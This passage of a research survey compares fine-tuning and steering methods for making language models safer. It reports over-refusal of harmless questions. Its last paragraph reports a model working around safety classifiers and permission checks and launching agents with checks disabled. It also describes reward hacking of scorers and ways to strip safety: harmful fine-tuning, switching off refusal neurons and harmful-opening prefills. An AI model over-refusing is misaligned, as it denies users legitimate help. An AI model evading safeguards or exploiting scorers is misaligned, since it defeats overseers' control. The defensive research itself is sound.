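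Li and colleagues suspect that λ therefore fell quickly, and Safe RLHF's update rule supports this. With their learning rate of 0.01 and a starting value of 1, λ would halve after about 56 updates and fall to 0.1 after about 500 if the average cost stayed at the starting model's −1.78. Cost would then have only 9% of the weight in each update to the model. This is still an inference, and a poor training run may also have contributed.

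Safe RLHF raised helpfulness while keeping the average cost below zero, as Li and colleagues' budget required. Their experiment is stronger evidence that Safe RLHF can fail to find the most helpful policy that a loose cost limit allows than that it cannot make a model safer.

The base model may also account for some of the difference. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) used DPO to train two models on the Safe RLHF project's safety preferences and tested them on 500 harmful instructions. The model based on Llama 3 gave safe responses 78.3% of the time, and the one based on Mistral 45.2%. A modified training method, POET, raised these figures to 87.3% and 82.1%. The choice of base model and training recipe can therefore change results by more than many of the reported differences between fine-tuning and steering. Separating these causes for Safe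 RLHF would require training the same base model with several training budgets, numbers of rounds and random seeds, which nobody has yet done.

### Larger models, longer conversations and reasoning

The ranking of the strategies may change with model size. Xu and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter GenARM guide to steer Tulu 2 models of three sizes and compared them with DPO versions of the same models on 805 general instructions. The steered model did better than DPO at seven billion parameters and almost as well at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it achieved just over 70% of DPO's improvement. The guide was the same size in every test, so a larger one might have closed the gap. The instructions mostly test helpfulness, and safety could scale differently. Chittepu and colleagues repeated their calibration on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and again met the budget, but they didn't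 repeat the comparison with fine-tuning.

The BeaverTails prompts are single questions, so results on them don't show whether a model stays safe when a user spreads a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages, or when the model acts as an agent. In such conversations, a multiplier calibrated on single questions might be too low, and a model fine-tuned on single questions might also fail.

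For models that reason before answering, a fair comparison would have to score the reasoning as well as the answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that these models distinguish safe from unsafe content better in their final answers than in their reasoning. A judge that sees only the answer would give the same score to a model with harmless reasoning and one that had worked out a dangerous method before refusing. The paper's training method rewards safety in both the reasoning and the answer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) proposes a steering method for making reasoning models safer at inference time, after they have been trained to reason about safety policies. With any reasoning model, best-of-N would have to generate the whole chain of reasoning for every candidate.

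## How does each strategy fail in use, and can they be combined?

The comparisons so far tested models as their developers left them. In use, other people may retrain a model, which can weaken its trained safety, or run it without steering, which removes that protection. They may also send it kinds of prompts that nobody tested. Both strategies can also produce outputs that score well only because the scorer is wrong. Several combinations reduce these weaknesses, and at least one large AI company already pairs a safety-trained model with separate checks at run time.

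### When someone fine-tunes a safe model

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. *SafeGrad*, by Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), measured how much a few harmful examples in that data can damage a model's safety. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, to classify the sentiment of sentences. The training set had 1,000 examples, including some harmful questions with harmful answers. They then asked the model 1,000 harmful questions and used a safety classifier to judge its responses. The table shows the percentage judged unsafe.

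| Method | 5% harmful data | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.90 | 51.00 | 53.80 |
| SafeInstr (adds safety examples to the data) | 3.10 | 16.70 | 37.50 |
| PTST (adds a safety prompt after training) | 3.70 | 7.30 | 19.70 |
| SafeGrad | 3.30 | 3.90 | 4.20 |

Fifty harmful examples were enough to make more than a third of the model's responses unsafe. The model still classified about 94% of sentences correctly, so a customer who checked only its classification accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

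SafeGrad computes one gradient for the customer's task and another for safety. When they conflict, it projects the conflicting part out of the task gradient and leaves the safety gradient unchanged. The safety gradient comes from a KL loss that keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to the original model's on 100 safety examples.

Yi and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are exactly opposed.

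| Share of harmful data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

The trend is clear, but the conflict is milder than the paper's word "severe" suggests. Even with entirely harmful data, the gradients are only about 9 degrees past perpendicular. With 25% harmful data, projection removes a component about 5% as long as the whole gradient. A small, persistent push could still add up over 1,000 training steps.

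Projection is also only part of SafeGrad. When 20% of the training data was harmful, 4.40% of SafeGrad's responses were unsafe, but this rose to 11.70% when ordinary refusal examples replaced the KL loss. With SafeInstr, which uses refusal examples without projection, 32.70% were unsafe. Some of the difference between the methods may come from the extra weight SafeGrad puts on safety, since it used a full batch of safety examples at every step, while they made up less than a tenth of SafeInstr's training data. The full SafeGrad method used almost four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning.

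### When the developer releases the weights

SafeGrad helps only if the company that runs the fine-tuning uses it. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them without it. Steering protects published models even less, because anyone who downloads the frozen model can run it without the scorer or the second model. Safe RLHF has an advantage for open models because its protection is in the weights, but anyone who downloads the weights can alter them.

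Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, try to make trained safety harder to remove before the developer loses control of the model. Earlier research had found that a small share of a network's neurons carries much of its refusal behaviour, so someone with access to the weights can disable refusals by switching those neurons off. NeuronGuard spreads the behaviour over more neurons:

1. At each layer, fit a simple linear classifier that tells harmful prompts from harmless ones by the neurons' activity, and select the 5% of neurons that most strongly indicate harm.
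2. Set those neurons to zero and train the rest of the network to refuse harmful prompts without them.
3. Repeat the search every 200 training steps, because refusal comes to depend on other neurons.

The training also includes the customer's task. If the task and safety gradients conflict, the software projects one of them, chosen at random.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack on neurons succeeded 89% of the time without a defence and 4% with NeuronGuard. NeuronGuard also reduced the success rates of five types of jailbreak from between 15% and 35% to 1% or less. Selecting the neurons only once, instead of repeating the search, raised the success rate of the attack on neurons to 29%.

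These are strong results, but the tests leave out two important cases. The attacks didn't include further fine-tuning on harmful data, which is the problem SafeGrad addresses. The usefulness tests covered sentiment, topics, grammar and arithmetic, so they wouldn't show whether a model refuses harmless questions, which training it to give a fixed refusal could plausibly cause. Arithmetic accuracy did fall on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 65% to 58%.

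Gao and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, NeuronGuard lowers an upper bound on the neuron attack's success rate. The proof assumes that an attacker can exploit each remaining safety neuron independently. Even when the upper bound falls, the actual success rate may not.

### Refusals that depend on the opening

In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's responses, where the model learns to write phrases such as "I cannot". If a response already has a compliant opening, the model is likely to continue it. Researchers are still working on this problem.

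In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) gave models the first ten tokens of a harmful response. The seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model then produced a harmful response 33.03% of the time, and Vicuna did so 68.18% of the time. SafeDecoding made almost no difference, with rates of 33.94% and 64.55%, because it steers only the opening. A steering method can therefore have the same weakness as the safety training it is meant to reinforce. Fine-tuning the models to recover from harmful openings reduced the rates to 1.20% for Llama 2 and 20.61% for Vicuna.

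*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to how language models generate text. Each token has to fit the text before it, so after an agreeable opening, the most consistent continuation is to comply. The paper argues that a model should be able to recognise harm and recover at any point in a response.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains a model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. This spreads the effect of safety training over the whole assessment rather than the first few tokens. But overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, so one part of the text still has a large influence. The training also made the reply itself more resistant, which limits the damage from a wrong decision.

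### Exploiting the scorer's errors

Both strategies search for high-scoring responses, and a more intensive search is more likely to find responses whose scores are too high. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

Suppose we rank all of a frozen model's responses from 0 to 1 by their scores. Each response's true value equals its rank, except that the top 5% got their scores through the scorer's mistakes and are worthless. Best-of-N then gives these results:

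| Number of draws | 1 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of returning a worthless response | 5% | 19% | 64% | 99% |
| Average true value | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The average score rises with every extra draw. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average true value changes direction at most once as the number of draws, N, grows. They propose finding that turning point from a sample of responses with known true values and stopping there.

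The theorem also covers the ideal policy that fine-tuning approximates, so fine-tuning doesn't avoid the problem of a bad scorer. Weakening the KL penalty corresponds to taking more draws. If the scores in the example equal the ranks, the ideal policy's average true value rises from 0.51 at β = 1 to 0.59 at β = 0.2, then falls to 0.33 at β = 0.05.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline in best-of-N with Llama-3.2-3B and up to 512 draws. They also tested a correction called caution. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the reward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

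| Test | Best-of-N, peak | Best-of-N, 512 draws | With caution, peak | With caution, 512 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The damage depended heavily on the kind of question. With the same reward model, accuracy fell by about 8 points on GSM8K and almost 16 on BIG-Bench Hard. The correction, trained only on GSM8K prompts, also worked less well on other benchmarks. So a developer who checks a scorer on one kind of prompt can't assume the same number of draws is safe for another.

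These tests measure correctness, but Wachi and colleagues' experiment with a Beaver reward model showed a similar decline in safety.

The evidence from training is less direct. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) built two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one from models trained with PPO and the other from models trained with DPO. The PPO version scored higher on the Beaver scorers for both helpfulness (2.47 against 2.00) and harmlessness (5.93 against 3.25), but it refused 69.8% of harmless factual questions, compared with 10.1% for the DPO version.

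A scorer that rates the first model higher fails to measure something users care about. Liang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning over-optimised harmlessness, but this is a hypothesis. A direct test would follow one training run and check whether independent ratings fall while the scorer's ratings keep rising.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal affects both strategies. In the same study, a model trained with Safe RLHF refused 21.2% of the harmless factual questions. Wang and colleagues tested Llama 2 on the harmless prompts in XSTest, and the ordinary chat model refused 20.0% of them. Fine-tuning the model to recover from harmful openings raised the refusal rate to 29.6%, and steering it with SafeDecoding instead raised the rate to 28.4%.

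These rates come from a language model that judged whether each response was a refusal. Counting responses that contain stock refusal phrases gave 49.2% for fine-tuning and 65.6% for SafeDecoding, but that count also includes responses that apologise and then answer.

### A small safe model that steers a large one

Wang and colleagues propose speculative safety-aware decoding (SSD), which gives a large model some of the benefits of safety training without changing its weights. They fine-tune TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, to recover from harmful openings, then use it to steer models with 7 or 13 billion.

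SSD builds on speculative sampling, a standard way to speed up generation. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which takes less time than generating them one by one. SSD adds safety with SafeDecoding's formula, which moves the large model's probability for each token towards the small model's by α times the difference.

The software also tracks the share of drafted tokens that the combined distribution accepts. On harmless requests, the models usually agree and the share is high, so the software uses a small α and mainly considers tokens that both models rank highly. On a harmful request, the large model may start to comply while the small one refuses, which lowers the share. The software then increases α and considers the top tokens from either model.

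Suppose the large model gives "Sure" 70% and "Sorry" 10%, while the small one gives them 5% and 85%. With α = 0.3, the setting for Llama 2 when the models agree, the formula gives "Sure" 50.5% and "Sorry" 32.5%. With α = 0.8, the setting when they disagree, "Sure" falls to 18% and "Sorry" rises to 70%.

After a harmful opening of ten tokens, SSD reduced harmful responses from 33.03% to 3.64% on the smaller Llama 2 model and from 25.15% to 3.33% on the larger one. On Vicuna, the rate was 10.91%, about half the rate after direct fine-tuning. With SSD, the model refused 20.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, barely more than without it. SSD also reduced the time per token by 29% on the 13-billion-parameter model, which is unusual for a steering method.

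The small model's weaknesses carry over too. On GSM8K, the larger Llama 2 model's score fell from 32.3% to 26.5%, though general instruction-following hardly changed. SSD also requires both models to have the same vocabulary. On Vicuna, it resisted other kinds of jailbreak slightly less well than SafeDecoding. Llama 2 and Vicuna are now old, but Wang and colleagues report similar results for Llama 3.

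### Weighting trained preferences afterwards

Liang and colleagues' own method separates the training of each preference from the choice of trade-off. They start from one base model, θ_base, and use DPO to train four versions of it: one more helpful, one less helpful, one more harmless and one more harmful. The less helpful and more harmful versions use the same preference pairs with the winners and losers swapped. Subtracting each from its opposite gives two "preference vectors", which the developer adds to the base model's weights:

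θ = θ_base + η_h · ( θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful ) + η_s · ( θ_harmless − θ_harmful )

Changing η_h or η_s takes seconds and requires no training. The resulting model runs as fast as any other of its size. This method offers some of the flexibility of controlled generation, though it isn't strictly controlled generation because it changes the weights.

The table compares the method with Safe RLHF on Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o rated helpfulness and harmlessness.

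| Measure | Safe RLHF | Preference vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.94 | 6.09 |
| Harmlessness | 8.44 | 8.04 |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 21.2% | 10.1% |
| Training time on eight GPUs | 19 hours | 4 hours |

In a separate evaluation, people ranked responses from four methods. Preference vectors won 77.5% of pairwise comparisons for helpfulness and 52.2% for harmlessness, while Safe RLHF won 31.8% and 55.0%. The two models may therefore represent different trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness. Training Safe RLHF with several budgets would show whether it could match the helpfulness of preference vectors at the same level of harm.

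As with *Panacea*, users shouldn't control this method's safety weight, since a negative η_s makes the model more harmful. The developer also has to keep a deliberately harmful model secure, as with SafeInfer.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

A developer can also use best-of-N to find good responses and then train the model to write them directly. *BOND* (2024) fine-tunes a model to match the distribution of best-of-N responses, so it needs only one draw to answer a user. *Faster WIND* (2024) speeds up this kind of training. Both papers are now historical, but they show how to move the extra computation from every answer into a single round of training.

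BOND can also repeat the process, using the updated model as the new starting point. If the model imitated best-of-4 perfectly in each round and the scorer stayed the same, two rounds would be equivalent to best-of-16 and three to best-of-64.

The scorer's errors compound in the same way. In the winner's-curse example, the average true value would fall from 0.62 after the first round to 0.39 after the second and 0.04 after the third. The errors would also now be in the model's weights, so removing them would require more training, even with a better scorer.

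The developer also gives up the flexibility of ordinary best-of-N. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that best-of-N needs only a new reward model when preferences change.

### A trained model with a separate classifier

Unlike steering, a classifier that checks the conversation leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. It can only allow or block a response, so it can't turn a dangerous answer into a useful partial one.

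*SafeThinker* (2026) combines both approaches. A gateway sorts requests by risk. High-risk requests get a fixed refusal, and uncertain ones go to a decoder that adjusts its safety controls during generation. Low-risk requests go to the model with an additional safety component, in case the gateway has misclassified them.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) describes how the company combines training with classifiers. Anthropic fine-tuned the model to follow the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but Fable, the public version, has stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so these safeguards are part of the service rather than the weights.

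For cybersecurity, Fable's safeguards work in two stages. A probe reads the model's hidden states in every conversation, without shifting them as hidden-state steering does, and flags conversations that seem related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and its result and the probe's together determine whether to block them. On most interfaces, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests. Because the safeguards blocked Fable throughout Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the company concludes that Fable gives users no more help with such tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

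False alarms are hard to avoid when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 harmful and about 10,000 harmless ones. Answering flagged requests with a weaker model frustrates users with harmless requests less than refusing does.

Anthropic deliberately accepted many such errors. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In the company's tests, the August update sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Professional work in areas such as virology and drug development remained blocked. Anthropic made these changes without retraining Fable itself, an advantage classifiers share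 with steering.

The blocks can affect some users much more than the overall rate suggests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to another model. But in June 2026, before the August update, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the safeguards cut Fable 5's accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 93.18% to 55.56%. Most people rarely ask such questions, but the restrictions were severe for biologists.

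Users can see when Fable switches to another model, but they may not notice when a system weakens an answer. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes an outcry over Anthropic's plan to limit, without telling users, how well Fable answers some requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limit with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Guided decoding raises the same issue because a steered answer looks like any other, so users depend on the operator to disclose the steering.

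Classifiers can fail too. Anthropic says that getting around Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult but possible. Its internal monitoring also found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 itself worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, apparently to finish a user's task. These cases, together with a few in which the model launched other agents with permission checks disabled, made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs.
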